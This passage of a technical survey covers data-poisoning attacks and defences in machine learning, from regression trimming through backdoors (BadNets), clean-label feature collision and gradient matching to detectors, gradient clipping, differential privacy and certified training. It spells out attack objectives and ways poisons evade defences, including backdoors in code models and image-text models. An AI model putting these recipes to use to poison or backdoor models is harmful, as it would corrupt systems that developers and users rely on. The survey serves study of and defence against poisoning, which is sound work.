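Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee for the choice of points and line with the lowest total squared error. Suppose there are 100 clean points and 20 poisons, the defence keeps 100 points, and the line fitted to the clean data has an average squared error of 1. Keeping exactly the clean points would give a total error of 100, so the best choice has a total of at most 100. At least 80 of the points it keeps are clean, because there are only 20 poisons, so the average error on those clean points is at most 100/80, or 1.25. In general, with α poisons per clean point, the line fits at least a share 1 − α of the clean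 points with an average error at most 1/(1 − α) times that of the line fitted to the clean data.

This holds for any poisons and any data. But it doesn't cover the remaining 20 clean points, which the line may fit badly, and TRIM may not find the best choice. In their experiments, Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM's errors were within 1% of those of a model trained on clean data.

TRIM also depends on knowing how many points to remove. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, ran it with guesses of the poison share from 0% to 10%. The error increased when the guess was too low, because poisons stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed honest points, some of which carried information the model needed.

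A more serious problem is that poisons need not have large errors. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack that weighs damage against the risk of detection. The attacker maximises

a × damage − (1 − a) × risk

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker chooses. Damage is the model's error on validation data. The risk depends on how far the poisons lie from two lines parallel to the clean regression line, one typical error above it and one below. With a = 1 the poisons are extreme outliers, and as a falls they move in among the clean points. Each poison then does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider using more poisons realistic where data come from sensors, because many devices share the same vulnerability and compromising another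 one takes little extra effort.

They tested TRIM, Huber regression (which gives large errors less weight) and SEVER (which discards points with outlying gradients) on four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use. Against the stealthiest attack, with a = 0.1, most of the defences gave a larger test error than no defence. Even against the most aggressive attack, some helped only when poisons made up less than about 15% of the data. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, so the defences failed even against attacks that were not tailored to them.

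A defence that discards a fixed number of points can do harm when it discards the wrong ones. In one illustration by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the poisons lie so close to the honest data that TRIM rejects several honest points and no poisons, and the line ends up further from the clean one than if TRIM had not been used. In another, TRIM starts to miss poisons once they exceed about 24% of the data, even though it is given the exact number of poisons. The researchers think that by then the poisons have pulled the line so far towards themselves that honest points have the larger errors.

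The proposed defence, BayesClean, sets the width of the band from the data. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each input a predicted value and a variance. The variance combines the estimated noise in the data with the uncertainty about the line. BayesClean rejects points whose value is too many standard deviations from the prediction. If poisons disagree with the honest data, the estimated noise increases and the band widens, so the defence doesn't have to discard a preset number of honest points. The defender needs neither an estimate of the poison share nor a trusted dataset.

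BayesClean was competitive when the share of poisoned points was low, and better than most of the alternatives when it was above 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. It was competitive in most of the tests on neural networks too. But defences sometimes increased the error in those tests, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that neural networks are harder to defend. All the attacks were designed against an undefended model. An attacker who knows about BayesClean could try to widen the band with some poisons and place the rest just inside it, and the experiments did not test the defence against such an attack.

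### What a region rule can still do

A region rule reliably removes crude poisons, such as the value 1,000 among numbers between −1 and 1, so the attacker has to use weaker poisons, and usually more of them. When the defender fixes the region from trusted data, the 2017 bound can also show in advance whether a linear model on that kind of data would survive the worst attack. It showed that models would mostly survive on the two image datasets but not on IMDB.

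Relying on trusted data is a difficulty because, as Koh and colleagues point out, a defender with a large trusted dataset could train on it alone and ignore the rest. A small trusted sample might be enough to locate two class centres, but they consider it an open question whether a small sample can stop attackers without also excluding unusual but legitimate examples.

They doubt that better detectors would solve the problem. If each of the 10,000 independent features from before follows a normal distribution, a poison 100 away in a single direction has the same probability density as a typical honest example, so even a perfect model of the honest data wouldn't flag it as improbable. If 3% of the data are such poisons, they move the average by 3 in that direction. The poisons are abnormal only as a group, and a rule that judges examples one at a time can't detect that.

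Even when the 2017 bound holds, it limits only the average error, so it offers little protection against targeted attacks. Later methods provided certificates for individual predictions.

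## Poisoned images for deep networks, 2017 to 2021

When Muñoz-González and colleagues poisoned a convolutional network in 2017, its overall error hardly changed. Other researchers were already trying backdoors and targeted attacks instead. Deep networks were much easier to poison in these ways, probably because a model with so many parameters can learn exceptions.

### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied what a dishonest firm can do when it trains a network for a customer. The firm copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them wrong labels and trains on the enlarged set.

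Suppose the trigger is a yellow square on a stop sign and the wrong label is "speed limit". Such an image has a high loss at first, so it has a large effect on the parameter updates. The network could reduce that loss by classifying every stop sign as a speed limit, but then it would misclassify the clean ones. Only the yellow square distinguishes the poisons from clean stop signs, so the network can fit both by learning that the square means "speed limit". Gu and colleagues found traces of this in their networks. In the one that classified road signs, three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the trigger was present.

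Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST digits, using one bright pixel in a corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. At least 99.9% of triggered images got the label the attacker wanted, while the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. The road signs came from a US dataset of 8,612 images. When stop signs carried a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, the networks classified 90% to 94% of them as speed-limit signs. The networks' average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, against 90% for a network trained only on clean images. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

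In these tests the attacker trained the whole network. To see whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on new data, the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that started from a US model without the backdoor. The backdoor was weaker after fine-tuning on clean data, but it survived.

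The other backdoor attack of 2017 did not require the attacker to control training. But both attacks used wrong labels, and anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see that the label is wrong.

### Feature collision and correct labels

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to poison a training set without mislabelling any images. Their attack exploits the structure of an image classifier, in which the early layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features and the last layer uses a linear boundary to separate the classes by these features. Developers with little data often use a form of transfer learning in which they download a trained network, freeze its early layers and train only the last one on their own images.

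Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a certain photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base b, and looks for a poison x:

choose x to minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) stands for the network's features of x. The first term moves the poison's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps the poison looking like the dog to a person. The weight β balances the two terms.

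Both terms can be small at once because tiny changes to many pixels add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1, and a feature adds half of them and subtracts the other half. Changing every value by 8/255 (about 3% of the range) in the right direction shifts the feature by about 96. Changing a single pixel by any amount shifts it by at most 3.

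The victim's staff see a dog in the poison image and label it "dog". The last layer then learns to put the image on the dog side of the boundary. Because the fish has almost the same features, it tends to end up on that side too.

Human inspection fails here because the label is correct. The attacker wants the image labelled as a dog, and a careful inspector will give it that label.

In the first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues froze the InceptionV3 network and trained only its last layer on 900 dogs and 900 fish from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They added one poisoned image, which was less than 0.06% of the data. They repeated this for each of 1,099 test images, and the attack succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The task favoured the attacker because the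 last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned image.

A single poison failed when the victim trained all the layers, because the early layers learned to separate the poison from the target and moved the poison's features back among those of its own class. Shafahi and colleagues therefore blended a copy of the target into each poison at 30% opacity and used 50 poisons made from different base images. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by taking a small network already trained on clean data and training it further with the poisons. With about 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird image as a dog about 60% of the time. The attack succeeded on 70% of airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with little confidence, against 53% of airplanes chosen at random.

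Feature collision also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's network, since another network computes different features. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, designed the convex polytope attack for unknown networks. Its poisons surround the target in feature space instead of sitting on top of it. A linear boundary that puts all the poisons on the dog side must also put every point between them there. The target then only needs to lie among the poisons, which is easier to arrange for several networks at once.

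### Gradient matching

A network trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so the attacker can't know its features in advance. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label attack to succeed in this setting. It approximated the two-level problem that Biggio and colleagues had solved for support vector machines by simulating a few training steps at a time. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor, while their own attack took less than four hours.

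They started from the simplest possible attack, which is to insert the target itself with the wrong label. An inspector would catch that, but its effect on training is easy to describe. Let h be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and g the average gradient on the training data. A training step of size η moves the parameters by −η × g, and for small steps

change in the loss on the mislabelled target ≈ −η × (g · h)

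If g and h point in roughly the same direction, g · h is positive. Every step then brings the network closer to the wrong answer, although the mislabelled target isn't in the training set. The attacker therefore alters correctly labelled images until their gradients add up to something that points the same way as h. With p₁ to pₘ as the gradients on the m poisons, the attacker minimises

1 − cos(h, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

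The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. After each step, a projection keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, so the images still look normal.

The attacker computes all this for one trained network, while the victim's parameters start from different values and keep changing. Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss on the mislabelled target keeps falling if the directions agree well enough and the steps are small enough. They couldn't prove that the directions would agree throughout training, so they measured the agreement. The average cosine stayed positive throughout a poisoned run but turned negative after an early phase of a clean run.

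With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (500 images) and pixel changes of at most 16/255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained from scratch. *MetaPoison* succeeded 42.5% of the time, and the feature-collision objective in the same framework 1.25%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of more than a million images poisoned and changes of at most 8/255, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. The ImageNet figures are rough because each usually comes from ten attempts.

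Two further tests show the attack's limits. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model the attackers couldn't see, the wrong label ranked first in one of five runs, even with more visible changes to the images. When the attackers used the same 1% budget on CIFAR-10 for four targets instead of one, the success rate per target fell to 36%.

### How dangerous were these attacks?

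In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues suspected that published success rates depended heavily on the set-ups researchers had chosen. One of the colleagues, Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, also co-wrote the attack papers *Poison Frogs!* and *Witches' Brew*.

They first reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time, running 100 trials for most settings. The attacks were feature collision, the convex polytope, and two backdoors with correct labels. The clean-label backdoor distorts an image to make its usual features harder to learn, then adds the trigger, which is easier to learn. The hidden-trigger backdoor, from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), uses feature collision to give a normal-looking image the features of an image with the trigger. The trigger itself appears only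 when the attacker uses the backdoor.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training, with random flips and crops | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Features learned from a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
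| Victim's architecture unknown | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | – | – |

The original convex polytope set-up already used a ResNet-18, and the original clean-label backdoor set-up already used an unknown architecture, so those two entries repeat the first row. For the convex polytope under standard training, the paper reports 19% in its body and 12% in its appendix.

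Each attack nearly failed under at least one ordinary condition, though the condition differed between attacks. Some of these weaknesses existed only because the attackers had not planned for the condition, so they gave victims no lasting protection. For example, random flips and crops move the pixels that the attacker has adjusted. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, random flips and crops cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. When the attackers also applied them while making the poisons, the success rate rose to 91%.

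The attack's failure on a mirrored target is harder to get around. Someone who wants a camera to overlook a particular car can't know exactly which picture the camera will take, so an attack that fails when the picture is mirrored will probably fail in the street. Backdoors have an advantage here because the trigger works on many pictures.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed that a budget given only as a percentage is a poor guide to an attack's success. When they enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000 and kept the share of poisons at 1%, the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%. When both attacks were tested in the same set-up, neither showed a steady trend. There was therefore no general answer, for these attacks, to whether the number or the share of poisons mattered more.

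They then proposed a standard test that limited pixel changes to 8/255. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time, averaged over three architectures, and none of the other five attacks reached 3%. It succeeded 45% of the time on the architecture used to make the poisons, but only 8% on the least similar one. Geiping and colleagues raised that 8% to 35% by making the poisons with six networks, two of each architecture.

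The attacks ranked differently in transfer learning. The Bullseye Polytope attack (2020) succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the frozen network and 8.5% when the attacker didn't. The people most at risk were therefore those who trained the last layer of a well-known public network on a small set of images from strangers.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also doubted that attackers could place enough images. They looked at the first 100 Google Images results for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. In a problem with 1,000 equally large classes, poisoning 10% of one class means poisoning 0.01% of the data, a fifth of the smallest ImageNet budget mentioned above. Their doubt is reasonable if the attacker has one website, but an attacker could post on many.

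They concluded that many of the older methods posed no practical threat, while some recent ones were concerning. Their conclusion seems right for clean-label attacks. Their comparison left out backdoors with wrong labels, such as those in *BadNets*, so it's no evidence that such backdoors are brittle.

These results are for the networks and small images of the time, and they don't show how vulnerable a current model is. Researchers have since applied the ideas to models that combine images with text. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that poisons such a model so that it represents images of one concept like images of another, and then writes about the wrong concept. The attack works on the same principle as feature collision.

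### Two detectors

Spectral signatures were designed to find backdoors. The method assumes that the poisons in a class share something in their features that the honest images lack. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describe the procedure. The defender does the following:

1. Train a network on all the data, poisons included.
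2. For each label, subtract the average features from the features of every example with that label.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most, using singular value decomposition.
4. Project each example onto v, and rank the examples by how far they lie from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the highest-ranked examples and train again.

Suppose a class has 900 clean images and 100 poisons, and the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the trigger shifts the poisons by 10 in one direction, the variance in that direction rises to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 10, and the method finds it easily. The class average lies 1 from the centre of the clean images and 9 from the centre of the poisons, so the poisons rank highest. If the trigger shifts the poisons by only 1, the variance rises to 1.09. That increase would not stand out in real data, where some directions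 vary much more than others.

In 2018, Koh and colleagues tested a similar detector, which missed poisons that formed a main direction of the data. Spectral signatures use such a direction to catch poisons as a group.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) tested its method on *BadNets*-style backdoors, which have visible triggers and wrong labels. It reports that the method often removed all the poisoned images. After retraining, the network misclassified triggered images at a rate within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

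The hidden-trigger backdoor evaded spectral-signature detection a year later, although its designers gave the detector the poisoned class. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisons, and the detector could flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found no poisons, and in its best case it found almost half. The designers' explanation is that the poisons' features were hardly separate from those of honest images. Researchers still use and adjust spectral signatures for models that process program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* reports backdoors in such models that worked every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

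In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed a defence against feature collision and the convex polytope. They reasoned that a poison labelled "dog" but with the features of a fish must have mostly fish around it. For every training image, Deep k-NN finds the k images with the nearest features and discards the image if its label isn't the most common among them. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't form a majority in any neighbourhood, so the defender needs only a rough upper limit on their number to choose k.

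On CIFAR-10 with k = 5,000, the defence removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and only 0.6% of the clean images. Removing the images furthest from the centre of their class, much as the sphere rule does, caught 395 of the poisons. But Peri and colleagues computed the features with a network they had first trained on clean data, which a defender may not have. They also used existing attacks, whose designers hadn't tried to evade the defence.

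*Bullseye Polytope* confirmed that the defence caught every poison once k was about twice their number. But it usually failed when the poisons outnumbered the clean images in the target's class, because most of each poison's neighbours were then other poisons. This can easily happen when the fine-tuning set is small. A large k also causes the defence to discard clean images. In one test, it had to discard more than 70 images, 45 of them clean, to stop the attack completely.

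Gradient matching undermined the assumption that poisons gather around the target. Its poisons don't, and their features are distributed much like those of clean images. Geiping and colleagues tested a general outlier filter (not Deep k-NN) on a class of 5,000 images that contained 2,000 poisons. Of the 500 images it removed, 248 on average were poisons, compared with the 200 expected from removing 500 at random.

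## Limiting what each training step can do, from 2018

Training changes a model's parameters only through gradient steps, so poisoned examples that get past both human inspectors and filters still have to act through those steps. From 2018, several research groups tried to limit the effect a few examples can have on a step.

### Robust averages of gradients

An ordinary step moves the parameters along the mean gradient, and a single extreme value can move a mean any distance. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, kept the step but replaced the mean:

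θ(new) = P(θ(old) − η × r)

Here r is a robust average of the gradients g₁ to gₙ, and it provides the protection against poisons. P projects the result onto the allowed set of parameters, which keeps the parameters in a range where the proof works.

With a single parameter, the defender can get a robust average by discarding the most extreme values and averaging the rest. Doing this separately for each of many parameters lets small errors add up. If poisons can shift each of 10,000 parameters' averages by 0.01, the whole gradient can be wrong by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Prasad and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that Lai and colleagues had published in 2016. It relies on the fact that poisons which shift the mean in some direction also increase the variation in that direction:

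1. Discard gross outliers.
2. Find the directions in which the remaining gradients vary most, and divide the space into a half with much variation and a half with little.
3. In the half with little variation, take the ordinary mean, because the poisons can't have shifted it far.
4. Repeat these steps in the other half until only one direction is left.

The guarantee concerns the distance between the current parameters and the best ones, meaning those with the lowest expected loss on clean data. Suppose r differs from the true clean gradient by at most α × distance + β. Then for a suitable step size

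distance after the step ≤ κ × distance before the step + η × β

where κ is below 1 if α is small compared with the curvature of the loss. Take κ = 0.9, η × β = 0.01 and a starting distance of 10. After 50 steps the distance is at most 0.15, and further steps bring the bound down towards 0.1 but never below it. The poisons determine that floor. With unlimited data it is proportional to √(ε × log p), where ε is now the poisoned share of all the data and p the number of parameters. Four times as many poisons double the floor, while going from a thousand parameters to a million raises it by only about 40%.

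The proof requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction, which excludes neural networks. The gradients from clean data must not contain too many extreme values, and the share of poisoned examples must stay below a limit. The proof also assumes that the poisoned examples come from a fixed distribution and mix with the clean data at random, so it does not cover a stronger attacker who reads the clean data first and designs the poisoned examples around it.

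Prasad and colleagues tested their method on linear regression data in which 10% of the points were simulated outliers, with inputs far more spread out than the clean ones. Its error stayed close to 0.1, roughly the best possible, while the errors of the other methods, including TORRENT, which works much like TRIM, grew with the number of inputs. In a similar test of classification with many inputs, ordinary logistic regression got nearly every label wrong. None of these outliers came from an attacker who knew the defence. Their method, like the 2012 attack on support vector machines, is hard to apply to large networks, because its matrix has a row and a column for every parameter.

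For clean data that naturally contain extreme values, Prasad and colleagues used a different average. They split the gradients into groups, averaged each group and took the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the group averages. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) restates a convergence bound for linear regression on such data. The geometric-median method resembles the median of ten group means described earlier, except that all the groups share one set of parameters. Once a poison has shifted those parameters slightly, the next gradient changes in every group.

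### Removing gradients that stand out together

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, let training finish before looking for poisons. Their defence works like this:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its projection onto v.
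5. Remove examples with high scores and train again, until the total score is low enough.

Spectral signatures use nearly the same procedure on a network's features. The advantage of using gradients is that a harmful group of poisons must leave a trace in them. When training finishes, the average gradient over all the data is about zero. Suppose the clean examples still have an average gradient of 1 in some direction, so the model would keep moving without the poisons. If the poisons are 1% of the data, their average gradient in that direction must be −99 to cancel the clean gradient. If the clean gradients have a variance of 1, the poisons raise the overall variance to about 100, which makes the direction easy to find.

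A more careful attacker might cancel a clean gradient of 0.1, which would only double the variance. In general, poisons that keep the variance near its clean level can cancel a clean gradient of about √ε, which is 0.1 for a 1% share. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 9/10, the clean gradient at the final parameters is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus a term for inexact training. σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the clean examples' gradients in every direction. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and it holds even if the attacker inspects the clean data and replaces any fraction ε of it.

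The same reasoning applies to the earlier example with 10,000 features, where 3% of the data lay 100 from the centre in a single direction. Together, these poisoned points raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 290. To avoid standing out, they would have to be so close to the centre that they moved the average by about 0.17 instead of 3.

If the loss is convex, a small gradient on the clean data means that the model is nearly as good on average as the best one. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the gradient can also be small at a bad local minimum. Like the 2017 bound, the proof covers only the average loss, so it gives no guarantee against a targeted attack.

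Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron spam data with the attack method of Koh and colleagues, in 96 settings. With 1% poisoned data, the most damaging attack raised Sever's test error from 3% to 7.34%. The other defences had test errors of between 13.43% and 20.48% against the attacks that damaged them most. With 3% poisoned data, Sever's error rose to 13.53% at worst. The first trained model classified some poisons correctly, so their gradients were zero, and they did harm only after Sever had removed the more obvious ones. A third round of removal brought the error down to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused this problem.

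On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% poisons, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 without poisons. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they mainly removed clean points.

The attacks in these tests were only partly adaptive, because the researchers tuned their settings to hurt Sever as much as possible but used attacks designed to defeat other defences. The experiments also removed a fixed share of examples in each round, while the proof requires a random threshold. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested the stealthy regression attacks of 2026 on Sever, and the results suggest that the findings on spam and drug data don't carry over to every problem.

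### Clipping as projection

Clipping every gradient to a maximum length C is much cheaper:

clip(g) = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Clipping with C = 1 shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). This is the nearest point within distance 1 of zero, so clipping is a projection onto a ball of radius C. In the 99-number example, clipping with C = 2 cuts the outlier's gradient from 2,000 to 2. The mean then moves to about 0.01, the same as when the defender projects the number itself. The defender needs to know only how long honest gradients usually are, not where the honest values lie.

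Suppose a network trains with a step size of 0.1, C = 1 and batches of 128 examples. Each time a poison appears in a batch, it moves the parameters by at most 0.1 × 1/128 = 0.00078. Over 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, one poison can move them by at most 0.039. But 500 poisons that always push in the same direction can move them by up to 19.5, so clipping alone gives little protection against an attacker who can insert many poisons.

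Even for a single poison, 0.039 is not a certificate, because the sum includes only the poison's own pushes and not the changes in the clean gradients once the parameters have moved. Sometimes those changes undo the damage, as in the example of the mean, where the clean numbers pull the mean back. But suppose the clean loss has two valleys, at θ = −10 and θ = 10, with a ridge between them at 0, and training has reached θ = −0.0005. Without the poison, the clean gradients take the model to −10. If the poison pushes it by 0.00078, it crosses the ridge and the same clean examples take it to 10, so one appearance of one poison changes the result by 20. The loss of a neural network can have many such ridges.

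### What differential privacy guarantees

Adding random noise to the clipped gradients makes a proof possible, because a small push then gets lost in the noise. This is how differentially private training works. Its original purpose is to stop a model from revealing who was in its training data. A training method is differentially private with parameter s if inserting or deleting one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most eˢ. (The version that people use for neural networks also permits a small additional difference.)

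The outcome can be anything, including "the trained model reads this stop sign as a speed limit". For k insertions or deletions, the factors multiply:

probability with k poisons ≤ e^(k × s) × probability without poisons

Suppose that training on clean data produces the misreading 1% of the time and s = 0.1. With 10 poisons, the probability is at most 2.7%, and with 20 it is at most 7.4%. With 47, the bound exceeds 100% and so is useless. If s is 1, the bound exceeds 100% with five poisons. The guarantee holds for any poisons, including those of an attacker who knows the defence. But it weakens exponentially as the number of poisons grows, and a smaller s requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. It also describes the chances over many training runs, so the owner of one finished model can't use it to determine whether that model is sound.

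In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that Ma and colleagues had already derived a bound of this kind on the number of poisons, but had evaluated it only on synthetic attacks. Hong and colleagues asked the more practical question of whether clipping and noise help when the noise is too weak for a useful guarantee.

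### Gradient shaping in practice

Their starting point was that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. They called any method that reduces these differences gradient shaping, and used differentially private training as an example.

Limiting each training step worked best against a single poison. In these tests, trained models were retrained on data containing one feature-collision poison. For logistic regression on purchase records, clipping to C = 0.1 lowered the attack success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same limit lowered the success rate of attacks on a convolutional network from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise gave about the same protection on CIFAR-10, and the network lost 15% of its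 accuracy.

An attacker with more poisons could get around clipping. On the purchase records, the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping limit tested. The strictest limit raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43, which is still small. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7.14% but also reduced the model's accuracy by 74.8%. Hong and colleagues explain that clean gradients shrink as the model learns while the noise stays the same size, so late in training the noise keeps the model from learning more from the clean data.

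They also tried indiscriminate attacks on a classifier of dresses and coats. With 40 poisons for every 100 clean images, random wrong labels reduced accuracy by 2.8% without clipping and by 1.1% with C = 4. Clipping didn't help against the attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, and a limit of C = 2 increased the loss of accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack inserted 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. Clipping shortens each copy's gradient, but thousands of short gradients in the same direction still add up to a large step.

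The weakness to this attack seems real, because an attacker can disguise the duplicates, as Koh and colleagues had pointed out. Hong and colleagues nevertheless call the attack unrealistic.

The attackers in these experiments didn't adapt their poisons to clipping and noise, but others have since done so. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 attack that gets past differentially private training by treating gradients as the defender does when computing the poisons. It also notes that gradient matching had been adapted to work against differentially private training.

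### Training against simulated poisons

Adversarial training was originally a defence against attacks at the time of use. For every training image x with label y, the defender looks for the small change Δ that raises the loss most, and trains on the changed image:

choose θ to minimise the average of (highest loss on (x + Δ, y) over all allowed Δ)

The inner search usually takes a few steps of projected gradient ascent, the procedure that attackers use to make poisons.

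Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, applied ordinary adversarial training to indiscriminate attacks that change every training image slightly and leave the labels correct. The argument for it is short. If the attacker changed each pixel by at most 8/255, the original image lies within 8/255 of the poisoned one. A defender who searches that whole neighbourhood for the highest loss therefore finds a loss at least as high as the loss on the original:

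loss on the original ≤ highest loss within 8/255 of the poisoned image

By pushing down the right-hand side, the defender also limits the loss on clean images that nobody but the attacker has seen.

The inequality is useful only if training can make the right-hand side small. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023) introduced an attack that exploits this condition. The attack changes the training images so that the features of different classes overlap, and adversarial training has trouble separating them. It lowers accuracy even when the defender trains against changes as large as the attacker's. The inequality still holds, but its bound is too high to be of much use.

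Targeted attacks need a different simulation, since the attacker leaves most predictions alone. Geiping and colleagues had the defender run a poisoning attack inside training. Some of them had also designed gradient matching, the attack they use as their main example. For each batch, the defender does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into pretend poisons and pretend targets.
2. Choose the most common label among the pretend poisons as the wrong label for the targets.
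3. Change the pretend poisons within a pixel limit, so that training on them would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Train on all the images with their correct labels.

The network thus learns to classify a target correctly despite training images designed to prevent it. Five steps of gradient matching per batch are enough, instead of the original 250, because the defender can use the victim's network itself at its current stage of training, while a real attacker has to rely on a surrogate. Even five steps add considerably to the computation needed for training, because the defender repeats them for every batch.

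The defender needs no clean data and doesn't have to know the real target, but must choose the pixel limit in advance. If an attacker exceeds that limit, the network faces larger changes than it was trained on. Geiping and colleagues report that the defence withstands adaptive attacks and loses less accuracy than differentially private training or ordinary adversarial training. But the 2023 reply to Tao and colleagues shows how a later attacker can find a weakness that earlier ones missed.

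Their method also explains why mixup, a popular form of data augmentation, gives some protection. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images. A simple poisoning attack lays a faint copy of the target over another image, as Shafahi and colleagues did in *Poison Frogs!*. A defender who simulates that attack during training ends up doing mixup.

### Dropping isolated gradients

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) looked for poisons during training by finding examples whose gradients have few close neighbours. An effective clean-label poison needs a gradient similar to that of the mislabelled target, which moves it away from the gradients of honest images with the same label. When the pixel changes are small, only some of the attacker's images achieve this, and their gradients end up isolated. The defence drops examples with isolated gradients as training goes on.

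Sever looks for a group of gradients that point in similar directions, whereas the other check drops isolated examples. An attacker could avoid the isolation check by surrounding each effective poison with near copies, but the copies would add to the variation that Sever measures, so avoiding both should be harder than avoiding either. The drawback of dropping isolated examples is that rare clean examples are isolated too. A photograph of an unusual breed of dog may have few neighbours, and a model that never trains on such pictures will probably do worse on them.

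### Bounding every model that training could reach

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, returned to the problem of the clean gradients that change once the parameters have moved. Instead of one value per parameter, they keep an interval that contains every value the parameter could have reached under any permitted attack. At the start, each interval is a single point. At every step they compute a lower limit a and an upper limit b on the average gradient, for all parameters in the current intervals and all permitted poisons, and then update the ends:

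lower end(new) = lower end(old) − η × b

upper end(new) = upper end(old) − η × a

After training, the method runs an input through the network with intervals in place of numbers. If one class scores above all the others throughout these intervals, no permitted attack could have changed the prediction. This holds even if the attacker knows the model, the data and the order of the batches.

The method needs gradient clipping if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples. Without it, one poisoned example could have a gradient of any size, and the intervals would be infinite after the first step. If the attacker can only change existing examples by a limited amount, the method works without clipping, so training is unchanged. The method can bound overall accuracy, the model's output on a chosen input or the success of a backdoor, and it usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

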